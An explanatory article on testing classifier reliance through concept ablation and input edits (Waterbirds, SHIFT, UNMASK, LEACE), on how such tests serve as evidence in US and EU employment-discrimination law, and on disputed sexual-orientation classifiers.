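A researcher can create a classifier with a known weakness by training it on biased data. If every photograph of a landbird shows a forest, the classifier can learn to recognise forests instead of birds. It may not do so, however, so the researcher checks by testing it on data where landbirds and forests are uncorrelated.

The Waterbirds dataset, built for this purpose, consists of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the training images, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Bhalla and colleagues trained a probe on SpLiCE codes of these images. The codes reflected the planted correlation. The average weight of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds in the training images, but 0.010 and 0.008 in the more balanced test images.

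They then removed the probe's weights on "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase that included "forest". The probe's accuracy changed as follows:

| Probe | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| before removal | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| after removal | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The ablation correctly showed that the probe relied on the background. But it shrank the gap between the two groups only from 50 points to 37, so someone who took this reduction as the full extent of the reliance could have greatly underestimated it.

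The recovery may be incomplete for several reasons. Other words for land may have remained in the codes. The probe may also have recognised land by the absence of words such as "lake", which deleting words can't correct. And some waterbirds may be hard to recognise from the bird alone. A probe trained on balanced data would help to separate the last explanation from the others, because its errors can't come from the planted correlation. Bhalla and colleagues don't report one. If such a probe reached 0.65 on waterbirds on land, the removal would have recovered 12 of 17 possible points, but if it reached 0.90, the removal would have recovered only 12 of 42.

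The results also leave out birds on water. Removing any evidence for "landbird" pushes predictions towards "waterbird", which raises accuracy on waterbirds whether or not the removed words describe the background. Accuracy on landbirds photographed on water would help to rule out this explanation. The decompositions of these images should contain few forest words, so removing the right concepts should hardly change the predictions.

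### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a stronger correlation into their training data. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

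Their method, SHIFT, looks for the cue inside the language model that processes the biographies. Sparse autoencoders first split the model's activity at many layers into features. A gradient-based approximation then identifies the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person inspects the texts that activate each of these features, judges whether the feature is relevant to the profession, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. The researchers removed 55 of 67 features for the small model Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

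The first two columns below are the reported accuracies, in per cent. The gender column gives the percentage of outputs that match the person's gender if "professor" stands for a man and "nurse" for a woman. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Half of the balanced biographies fit the training pattern, so each output for them is right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. Each output for the other half is right about exactly one of the two. The accuracy is therefore profession + gender − 50 on the first half and profession − gender + 50 on the second.

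| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Biographies that fit the pattern | Biographies that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Pythia, features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Pythia, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| Gemma, original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, features removed | 76.0 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemma, trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 50.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

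The original Pythia classifier followed gender in about three quarters of the biographies where gender and profession pointed to different answers, so it clearly relied on gender. The ablation detected this reliance. Removing the gender features raised accuracy in the worst of the four groups from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing the same number of random features left it at 24.4%.

Marks and colleagues also tried choosing the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. This gave the same overall accuracy as the human choices (88.5%) but lower accuracy in the worst group (62.9%). The human judgements were evidently good, but the researchers knew they had planted gender as a cue, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would recognise a cue they didn't already know about.

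A common way to summarise such results is the spurious correlation removal score. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

> score = (A<sub>abl</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>) / (A<sub>oracle</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>)

Here A<sub>base</sub> is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A<sub>abl</sub> its accuracy after the removal, and A<sub>oracle</sub> the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means that the removal didn't help, and 1 means that it helped as much as balanced training data would have. For Pythia, the score is

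> (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86

For Gemma, the score is only 8.3/27.3, or 0.30, even though the removal left almost none of the classifier's reliance on gender. The last two columns of the table show that the difference in accuracy between biographies that fit the pattern and those that break it fell from 63.8 points to 3.0. The score is low because the removal also made the classifier worse at recognising professions.

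Much of that damage looks like a shift in the threshold. Accuracy in Gemma's worst group was 50.0% after the removal. Given the averages in the table, this group must be one of the two that break the pattern, and accuracy in the other must have been about 99%. So the classifier was right about almost everyone in one profession but only half of those in the other. Setting a feature to zero removes its average contribution, which the head's constant term may have been balancing. Replacing the features with their averages would avoid this problem.

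Marks and colleagues instead retrained the head on the original biased biographies after removing the features. Accuracy rose to 93.1% for Pythia and 95.0% for Gemma, and the outputs matched gender only 52% of the time for both models. This is a demanding test of the removal, because gender perfectly predicted the label in those biographies, so the new head would have benefited from any trace of gender it could easily use.

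A tester should report the removal score together with the accuracies used to compute it. When A<sub>oracle</sub> is close to A<sub>base</sub>, small random differences in accuracy change the score a lot. If A<sub>oracle</sub> is 92% and A<sub>base</sub> is 90%, for example, one extra percentage point of accuracy after the removal raises the score by 0.5.

### What happens without careful selection

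Gadgil and colleagues ran an automated version of SHIFT on Pythia-70M. They used autoencoders at a single layer and picked the 20 features that contributed most to a gender probe. They compared one large autoencoder with two ways of combining eight smaller ones. In bagging, the eight train separately on the same data. In boosting, each one learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. The removal scores were:

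| Professions | One large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

With the accuracies from Marks and colleagues, the best score in the table would correspond to an improvement of about 2 points, compared with their 26.6. The classifiers had learned from data in which gender and profession were correlated, yet removing 20 gender features barely helped. A tester who relied on this result would wrongly conclude that the classifiers hardly used gender.

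Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did worst because its eight autoencoders learn many similar gender features, so removing 20 leaves others that carry the same information. Related words caused the same problem in the badge example. By their description, Gadgil and colleagues trained the modified classifier after the removal, so it could have learned to use whatever gender information remained, which may also explain the low scores. The scores are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often an ablation misses reliance in a fixed head.

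### How easy the biography test is

The biographies contain words that directly reveal gender, such as "she", "his" and "Mr". A later reanalysis of the Pythia experiment found that these words explain most of SHIFT's success. Ten of the 55 features came from the model's embedding layer, where each feature can depend on only a single word or part of a word.

| Features removed | Accuracy | Worst group |
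|---|---|---|
| all 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| the 10 from the embedding layer | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| the other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

The two partial removals raised accuracy by about 24 and 22 points, but the full removal raised it by only 27. Their effects overlap because the later layers compute their features from the embedding layer, so once the words for gender are removed, many of the later gender features have little left to respond to.

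The reanalysis also included a test without autoencoders, in which gendered pronouns and titles were deleted from the biased biographies before a classifier was trained. Accuracy was 86.5% with the layer of Pythia that SHIFT had used and 93.7% with an earlier layer, where accuracy on the worst group was 89.2%. The edited biographies probably still revealed gender indirectly, as they did for Jourdan and colleagues, but the classifiers mostly relied on the profession. Deleting a list of words therefore worked about as well as SHIFT, which requires trained autoencoders and hours of human judgement.

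SHIFT's success on the biographies shows that an ablation can remove a cue that consists mostly of a few words. It doesn't show whether SHIFT succeeds or fails on harder cues. Gender presentation in a badge photograph is less concentrated than pronouns in a biography, so we should expect an ablation to miss more of it. Removing "glasses", as Bhalla and colleagues did with the celebrity photographs, is closer to the biographies in difficulty.

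### Planting reliance in copies of the software

A tester can't learn from public datasets how well an ablation works on badge photographs. But the tester can plant the correlation in the company's own data, because linear heads take little compute to train once the embeddings exist. The tester labels photographs by sharpness, selects a training set in which most of the sharp ones show men, and trains a head on their embeddings. The tester trains another head on a set in which sharpness and gender are unrelated, then uses matched photographs to find out which heads rely on gender presentation.

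Suppose the tester trains 100 heads of each kind, the matched photographs confirm their reliance, and the ablation gives these results:

| Heads | Ablation finds an effect | Ablation finds no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that rely on gender | 72 | 28 |
| 100 that ignore it | 8 | 92 |

If a head was equally likely to rely on gender or not before the test, finding an effect raises the probability that it does to 72/80, or 90%. Finding no effect lowers the probability to 28/120, or 23%. These rates are still uncertain with 100 heads. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 4% to 15%, and even that is too narrow if the heads share many training photographs.

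Training the head on biased photographs is a better way to plant the reliance than setting its weights by hand, because the trained head can come to rely on gender in ways the tester didn't choose, including through proxies and directions that the dictionary doesn't cover. It would be easier to write the weights by hand and add a multiple of the "woman" atom, but deleting "woman" would then remove exactly what the tester had put in, and the test would be nearly as circular as a deletion score.

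The tester should also vary the strength of the planted correlation. An ablation that detects reliance on gender in a head trained with 95% men among the sharp photographs may miss it in a head trained with 60%. The vocabulary, the list of gender words and the threshold for an effect must be the same for the heads whose reliance is known and for the company's head, because the measured error rates are for a test with those settings.

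### Changing the input

To test reliance by editing the input, the tester makes two versions of an image or text that differ in one cue, runs both through the complete classifier, and compares the outputs. This requires no dictionary, sparse code or reconstruction, and it measures reliance as defined in the first section if the edit changes only the cue.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this for text classifiers. Its main experiment used BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of the training sentences and accidentally left clues. For example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for sentence pairs containing "never" as for other pairs.

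The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A second use of a language model rewrites texts so that a pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The pattern's own program confirms that it is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
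4. The classifier reads both versions. A pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa did not respond to three cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both models were trained on the same data. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of its label tenfold.

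These results would be a good test of ablation. The two models give 20 combinations of cue and classifier, 15 with confirmed reliance and 5 without. The three cues that only BERT uses are especially useful, because an ablation that reflects only correlations in the training data would give the same result for both models.

Edits can also introduce errors. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label. They acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else about a text fixed. When a text contained several of the patterns, they removed all of them at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. Their programs also can't express cues such as tone or topic.

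A lack of effect can mislead here too. On film reviews, the edits showed no reliance on any of the 13 sentiment patterns tested, with average drops below one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "terrible" are part of what makes a review negative. The classifier surely uses such words, but an edit that removes one and keeps the review negative has to leave or add others, so it only shows that the classifier doesn't need that particular word. An ablation has the same problem if it forbids "glasses" but lets the solver use "eyewear".

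Images are harder to edit than texts. Software that removes glasses from a face may also smooth the skin or brighten the eyes. To estimate the effect of such changes, the tester can use the same software to edit something irrelevant, such as a patch of the background, and measure how much the classifier's score changes. The tester can also avoid editing software by photographing the same person with and without glasses, but then has to control pose and lighting carefully.

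### Comparing edits with ablations

Agreement with input edits is the strongest support for an ablation's result, because the two methods fail for different reasons. An ablation can fail because the dictionary lacks a word, the residual contains the cue or the atom has the wrong name. An edit doesn't depend on the dictionary, the residual or the atom names, but it can leave visible traces or change a second cue. If both methods change the score similarly over many photographs, unrelated errors are unlikely to explain the agreement.

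For a linear head, we can write down how the two are related. Let **z** be the embedding of a photograph with glasses and **z′** the embedding after the edit. The ablation subtracts w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>j</sub>, and **e** stands for everything else that the edit changes in the embedding:

> **z′** − **z** = −w<sub>j</sub>**c**<sub>j</sub> + **e**
>
> effect of the edit = −w<sub>j</sub>(**u** · **c**<sub>j</sub>) + **u** · **e**

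The first term in the second line is the effect of the ablation (without rescaling). The second term contains the parts of the concept that the code missed, other words for it, anything that the encoder represents differently because of the glasses, and side effects of the edit. Made-up results for four photographs show how a comparison might look:

| Photograph | Score change after editing out the glasses | Score change after deleting "glasses" and "eyewear" |
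|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| B | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| C | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ablation gets the direction and the order right but accounts for only 41% of the total change. In this case a tester could trust it to detect reliance on glasses, but not to measure how large that reliance is. That percentage may be quite different for gender, so the tester would need matched photographs for that concept as well.

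The two methods can agree even when the concept is misnamed. If the edit that turns a woman into a man also removes her make-up, an effect of make-up can appear as an effect of gender in both methods.

Edits and ablations disagreed for Sharma's aircraft classifier, where blurring a region changed many more predictions than suppressing the feature that responded to it. For text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava provide a partial comparison, because they also used LEACE to erase the directions of the confirmed cues from the models' embeddings. One of their tasks was to detect toxic comments, where the cues included mentions of religion or ethnicity. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about eight demographic groups. These are the accuracies for the worst of the 16 combinations, in per cent:

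| Model | Original | Cues erased with LEACE | Head retrained on balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa | 55.7 | 64.6 | 72.1 |

The edits had shown that both models used these cues, and erasing the cues improved both models' worst results, so the two methods agree on the direction of the effect. With the retrained heads as the oracle in the removal score, erasure recovered 50% of the possible improvement for BERT and 54% for RoBERTa. These percentages may be too high, because a classifier trained on balanced data from the start might do better than the retrained heads.

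On the sentence pairs, erasure worked badly for BERT and lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. Some loss is expected, because the accidental cues help on test data that contains the same cues. But two other methods made BERT less dependent on the cues and lowered accuracy on the same test by at most 1.2 points. Most of the 15-point loss therefore probably came from LEACE removing information about meaning along with the cues. An ablation study that measured only the drop in accuracy would have greatly overestimated BERT's reliance on the cues.

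These accuracies are computed over groups of texts, so methods can agree on average while disagreeing about individual texts. A stricter comparison would measure how far each edit moved the classifier's score and check whether removing the cue from the original text's embedding moves it by a similar amount. It should include cues that the edits showed to be unused, because an ablation that finds an effect for every cue would also agree with the edits if only used cues were tested.

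## Using an ablation in a dispute about a classifier

An ablation with known error rates can serve as evidence of what a classifier uses. How much this evidence helps the woman whose badge photograph the software rejected depends on what she has to prove, which the law determines if she complains of discrimination.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers, among other things, from refusing to hire someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*). Lawyers call this disparate treatment. The claimant generally has to prove a discriminatory motive, though courts can infer one from the circumstances.

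A disparate impact claim requires no proof of motive. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which Black employees challenged a power company's rule requiring a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for certain jobs. The company hadn't designed either requirement to measure the ability to learn a particular job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The claimant has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by proposing an alternative with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt.

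EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, an employer discriminates directly if it treats a person less favourably on grounds of sex than it treats, or would treat, someone else in a comparable situation. It discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and using a proxy for sex can qualify. In Dekker (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. Both men and women can have long hair, so a rule against it would more naturally count as indirect discrimination.

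The American law on disparate impact is in dispute. An executive order of April 2025 told all federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact law low priority, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked whether the doctrine is constitutional as currently applied. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that unequal effects alone can't make an employer liable. The office would keep disparate impact only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Claimants would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, and employers could defend the practice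 by showing that it is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims before the opinion.

The opinion is not a court ruling. It doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, and some states have strengthened their own laws (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate-impact doctrine covers AI screening of job applicants. She chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such systems. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case is headed to the Supreme Court, so the law may change again.

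### What the ablation is evidence of

| Claim | What an ablation can support | What else the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The score depends on gender or a proxy | Evidence of motive |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | The score depends on gender | A comparison with a man in a similar situation |
| Disparate impact or indirect discrimination | A particular cue contributes to the gap between women and men | Outcomes by sex, and evidence on whether the employer can justify the practice |

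The American test of causation resembles the definition of reliance. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described it as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Taken literally, this means changing the applicant's sex but not her hair or make-up. An ablation only approximates that change, because deleting "woman" doesn't produce the embedding of a man.

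Title VII also covers decisions in which sex was one motivating factor among several. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without considering sex, a court can still find a violation, but it can't award damages or order the employer to hire the applicant. The difference between a changed score and a changed decision can therefore affect which remedies are available.

Even a clear effect from the ablation doesn't prove intent, because a company may have bought the software without knowing that it uses gender. The ablation is better evidence of intent if the company saw the result and kept using the software unchanged.

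An ablation cannot show whether outcomes are unequal. Suppose one company's software subtracts 0.1 from every woman's score, but its female applicants send sharper pictures, so 45% of women and 40% of men pass. Another company's software ignores gender and penalises blur. Its female applicants send blurrier pictures, so 30% of women and 50% of men pass. Deleting gender words would reveal an effect only at the first company, where women do better overall. Finding the gap at the second company requires comparing pass rates.

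That comparison may become harder to make. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC submitted for review a rule that would withdraw most of its guidance on selection tests, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep data for analyzing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An ablation can't replace these data if employers stop collecting them.

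Where the data exist, an ablation can help explain a gap by showing how much each word contributes to the difference in average scores. It can also suggest an alternative practice. If the software selects equally capable people with a smaller gap after the company removes "long hair", the claimant has a concrete proposal. But "equally capable" has to refer to performance on the job, not just agreement with the company's past decisions.

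### An employer and an applicant test the same software

Suppose an employer uses a linear head on CLIP embeddings to score a still image from each applicant's recorded interview, and invites everyone who scores above 0. The employer invites 150 of the 500 women who applied (30%) and 250 of the 500 men (50%). One of the rejected women complains.

When the employer's expert deletes "woman" from all the codes, six decisions change, and the employer says its software is neutral. The applicant's expert deletes twelve words, and 90 of the 350 rejected women now pass, so the applicant says the software discriminates.

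Both experts may have reported their results correctly. The next step is to delete the twelve words in stages, subtracting them from the original embeddings so that the test starts from the actual decisions. At each stage, the experts also delete equally many unrelated words with similar weights:

| Words deleted | Rejected women who now pass | The same after deleting unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
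| "woman" | 5 | 4 |
| and three other words for women | 21 | 9 |
| and five words for make-up, jewellery and hair | 78 | 14 |
| and three words for smiling | 90 | 17 |

The employer's test found almost no effect because one word contributes very little. The applicant's total of 90 is somewhat too high, because deleting unrelated words also lets 17 women pass. Most of the difference appears when the experts delete the words for make-up, jewellery and hair. The employer might defend a preference for smiling if the job involves customers, but would find it harder to explain why earrings matter.

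The experts should also apply the twelve deletions to the men. If 8 of the 250 rejected men now pass and none of the men who had passed now fail, the pass rates become 48% for women and 51.6% for men. The gap falls from 20 points to 3.6, so the words account for most of it. If 80 of the rejected men had passed, the words would have been lowering both groups' pass rates, and removing them would have narrowed the gap much less.

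The experts can help resolve their disagreement by running both ablations on copies of the head whose reliance on gender, or lack of it, they have established with matched pictures. Suppose the employer's version finds an effect in 8 of 100 heads that rely on gender and in 4 of 100 that ignore it. If a head was equally likely to be either kind beforehand, finding no effect raises the probability that it ignores gender only from 50% to 96/188, or 51%. If the applicant's version finds an effect in 76 of the heads that rely on gender and in 10 of those that ignore it, finding an effect raises the probability that a head relies on gender from 50% to 76/86, or 88%.

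The more direct test uses new recordings. Men and women give the same answers in the same room, once with make-up and once without. The average scores might be:

| | Without make-up | With make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Women | +0.02 | −0.12 |

Make-up lowers the score by 0.13 or 0.14 points, while being a woman lowers it by only 0.01 or 0.02. The applicant has little evidence that the software uses gender apart from make-up, but she has strong evidence that it penalises make-up, which women wear more often, so she would do better to argue disparate impact. If women without make-up had scored −0.10, the recordings would have supported a claim of disparate treatment instead.

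The software invited 30% of women and 50% of men, and neither expert's ablation changes that. With 500 applicants in each group, the difference is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation.

### How a party can steer the result

The employer's choice of a single word isn't the only way to make reliance disappear. Each side can influence the result with choices that look like technical details:

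| Choice | To make the effect look smaller | To make it look larger |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Include many near-synonyms and delete one | Include few, so that one word gets most of the weight |
| λ | Set it high and don't rescale the reconstruction | Set it high and rescale |
| Words to delete | Choose one word | Extend the list until decisions change |
| Removal rule | Forbid one word and solve again | Project out the directions of many words |
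| Threshold for an effect | Count only changed decisions | Count any change in score |
| Photographs | Include many that don't show the concept | Select borderline cases that do |

A high λ can serve either side because it shrinks a concept's weight, while rescaling enlarges whatever remains.

A party can also run many versions of an ablation and report only one, so a single reported result means little without the others. If each version has a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, 20 independent versions have a 64% chance of producing at least one such finding. An employer who wants a null result needs even fewer versions. If 60% of classifiers that rely on gender keep their decision after a removal, as in the earlier example, three independent versions have a 94% chance of producing at least one null result. In practice the versions use the same photographs and head, so their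 errors overlap and these percentages are too high.

In Shan and Mueller's *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the method of choosing what to delete changed the direction of the result. They asked the language model Gemma-2-9B to match professions with genders, races and levels of education, then deleted sparse autoencoder features selected either by their estimated effect on the answer or by their correlation with the demographic label. Deleting features selected by effect reduced gender and race stereotypes, and the model could still tell which names belonged to which group. For education, selecting by effect increased the bias, and selecting by correlation worked better.

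Their measure of bias also depended on the baseline they chose. They compared the model's answers with an even split for gender and race, but with American labour statistics for education. If 85% of nurses are women and a model labels 85% of nurses as women, it is unbiased relative to the workforce but heavily biased relative to an even split. Two experts who use different baselines could therefore agree on every output of the model and still disagree on whether an ablation made it fairer.

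To let the other side repeat an ablation, a party has to disclose:

1. the exact version of the encoder, the cropping and resizing of the images, the head and the decision threshold;
2. the photographs or their embeddings, and the rule for including them;
3. the complete vocabulary, and the image and vocabulary means used for centring;
4. the solver, λ and its definition, and any refitting of the weights;
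5. the words deleted, the reason for each, and whether the party chose them before seeing the scores;
6. the removal rule, including rescaling and the treatment of the residual;
7. the outcome measure, the threshold for an effect, and the results of deleting unrelated words;
8. the agreement between decisions on original and rebuilt embeddings, for each group and near the threshold;
9. the code, any random seeds, and the results of every version the party ran.

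The last item is the hardest to check, because a party can leave out the versions it didn't like. It would be safer for both sides to agree on the settings using half of the photographs and have a neutral expert run the test once on the other half.

Disclosing face embeddings exposes personal information, and disclosing enough exact scores lets the other side reconstruct a linear head completely. The employer may reasonably ask for a confidentiality agreement, but if it withholds the embeddings or the head, the other side can't repeat the ablation.

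### Finding bias inside a model

A claimant could also try to find the part of a model that produces a disparity. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, did this for a zero-shot classifier of 42 occupations. The encoder has 384 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image and are unrelated to the classifier's head. Each one adds a vector to the final embedding, so a tester can compare that vector with text embeddings or replace it.

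For each occupation, Yasser and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over all photographs of people in that job. They compared the average with descriptions of the occupation and of demographic groups, and used two thresholds to flag heads with a distinct demographic signal. They then replaced each flagged head's output with its average over all 25,416 photographs. This applies the earlier averaging rule to attention heads instead of named concepts.

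The measure of bias was Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predictions are distributed identically for men and women and 1 if the association between prediction and gender is as strong as possible. Replacing four attention heads reduced V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Replacing four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

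The meaning of 0.381 is unclear. Yasser and colleagues describe their measure as an average over the 19 occupations with significant gender disparities. But the five highest values they report for single occupations are 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255, so an average over 19 could be at most 0.28. They may have pooled all photographs instead, in which case part of the 0.381 reflects men and women in the dataset having different jobs. Even a perfect classifier would then have a V above zero, and the small drop would understate how much bias the replacement removed.

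The results for doctors are easier to interpret:

| Photographs of doctors | Classified as doctor | Classified as nurse |
|---|---|---|
| men, original | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| men, after replacement | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| women, original | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| women, after replacement | 29.6% | 55.3% |

The replacement cut the gap in how often people were misclassified as nurses from 38.8 to 18.6 points. One attention head in the last layer produced most of the improvement. But accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points, so an employer who adopted the change would have moved some of the errors to another group.

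An opposing expert would notice a weakness in how Yasser and colleagues chose the attention heads. They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that reduced V most without lowering accuracy, using the same photographs for which they report the result. They didn't select the random attention heads this way. The reduction is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random results, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and measuring V on the rest would settle whether it does.

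Replacing attention heads had much less effect for age, where replacing three changed V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Yet the classifier recognised 89.3% of young security guards and 44.8% of older ones. There were only 29 older guards, but the gap is large, and replacing these heads didn't reduce it. An employer couldn't use this null result to show that the classifier treats age groups alike.

Researchers have located race in language models in a similar way. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, made-up profiles of applicants whose race could be inferred from their names. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. Several prompts meant to make the decisions fairer failed. The researchers then found a subspace, a limited set of directions within a model's internal state, that carried information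 about race and affected the decisions. When they replaced its contents with the average over all races, Gemma's bias fell by 37 to 57%.

This is good evidence that the subspace affected the decisions. It doesn't show whether the remaining bias comes from other directions or from an imprecise estimate of the subspace. The subspace transferred poorly because changing the prompt's format could change how the model represented race. An expert should therefore test hiring software with the employer's exact prompt, and image software with pictures from the employer's own process.

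### Classifiers said to detect sexual orientation

Someone may also complain that a classifier doesn't measure what its developers claim. A well-known dispute began with Wang and Kosinski's *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018). They used VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, to compute embeddings of dating-site photographs, then fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier identified the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. Wang and Kosinski said the classifier used both fixed features, such as nose shape, and changeable ones, such as grooming. They considered the results consistent with a theory that links sexual orientation to hormones before birth.

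Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell disagreed in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses and facial hair. They also argued that the angle of a selfie can change the apparent shape of a jaw or forehead. On this view, the classifier may have detected how people present themselves in dating profiles.

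Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) supported parts of both accounts. With new dating-site photographs, a similar classifier was 68% accurate for men and 77% for women. A classifier trained on heavily blurred faces was still 63% and 72% accurate, so much of the information was in colours and brightness. But deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and head pose didn't alter the predictions, which is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' explanation. Leuner didn't settle how much of the accuracy came from face shape and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

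A concept ablation could have tested some of these explanations separately, but SpLiCE can't decompose VGG-Face embeddings because VGG-Face has no text encoder to supply the atoms. A tester could train a new classifier on CLIP embeddings of the same photographs, though the result would apply only to that classifier. Suppose the new classifier also picks the gay man in 81% of pairs, and deleting words for glasses, facial hair and grooming reduces this to 62%. The deleted words would account for 19 of the 31 points above chance. If deleting the same number of unrelated words had little effect, this would support the critics' explanation for the CLIP classifier.

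If accuracy stayed at 81%, the tester couldn't conclude that the classifier uses face shape. Information about camera angle and lighting could be in the residual, and a vocabulary of common caption words may have no precise terms for either. A drop in accuracy after deleting "jaw" would be ambiguous too, because a camera angle can make a jaw look wider.

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a gender classifier that relied on lipstick. A heatmap highlighting parts of the face could show that the mouth mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to lipstick, a smile or a moustache. FaceX therefore also shows the image patches with the largest effect in each region. Deleting the concepts "lipstick" and "smile" separately would test which one the classifier relies on by changing its input.

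A classifier can reach high accuracy without information about anyone's real orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) had two commercial image generators alter AI-generated faces to look "gay" or "straight". New classifiers told the two sets apart with 83 to 88% accuracy, but their accuracy stayed near 50% when separating two halves of the same set. The faces don't belong to real people, so the classifiers must have learned the generators' stereotypes. This doesn't show that Wang and Kosinski's classifier did the same with real photographs.

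Datta and colleagues also measured how much each face region mattered to a classifier built on CLIP embeddings. For female-looking faces labelled "gay", hair received 49% of the total, skin 35%, and the eyes 0.3%. Larger regions tend to receive larger shares under this measure. FaceX avoids this by dividing each region's total by its number of pixels. Ablating "short hair" could have tested more directly whether the CLIP classifier used the stereotype that Datta and colleagues suspected.

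Some of the objections aren't about which concepts a classifier uses. Santo (2024), in *Facing Identity*, asks whether a person's innate characteristics can be inferred from a face at all. An ablation can't answer that because it tests what affects the classifier's score, not how the score relates to the person. It also can't explain whether a feature correlates with sexual orientation in a set of photographs because of biology, fashion or the customs of a dating site.

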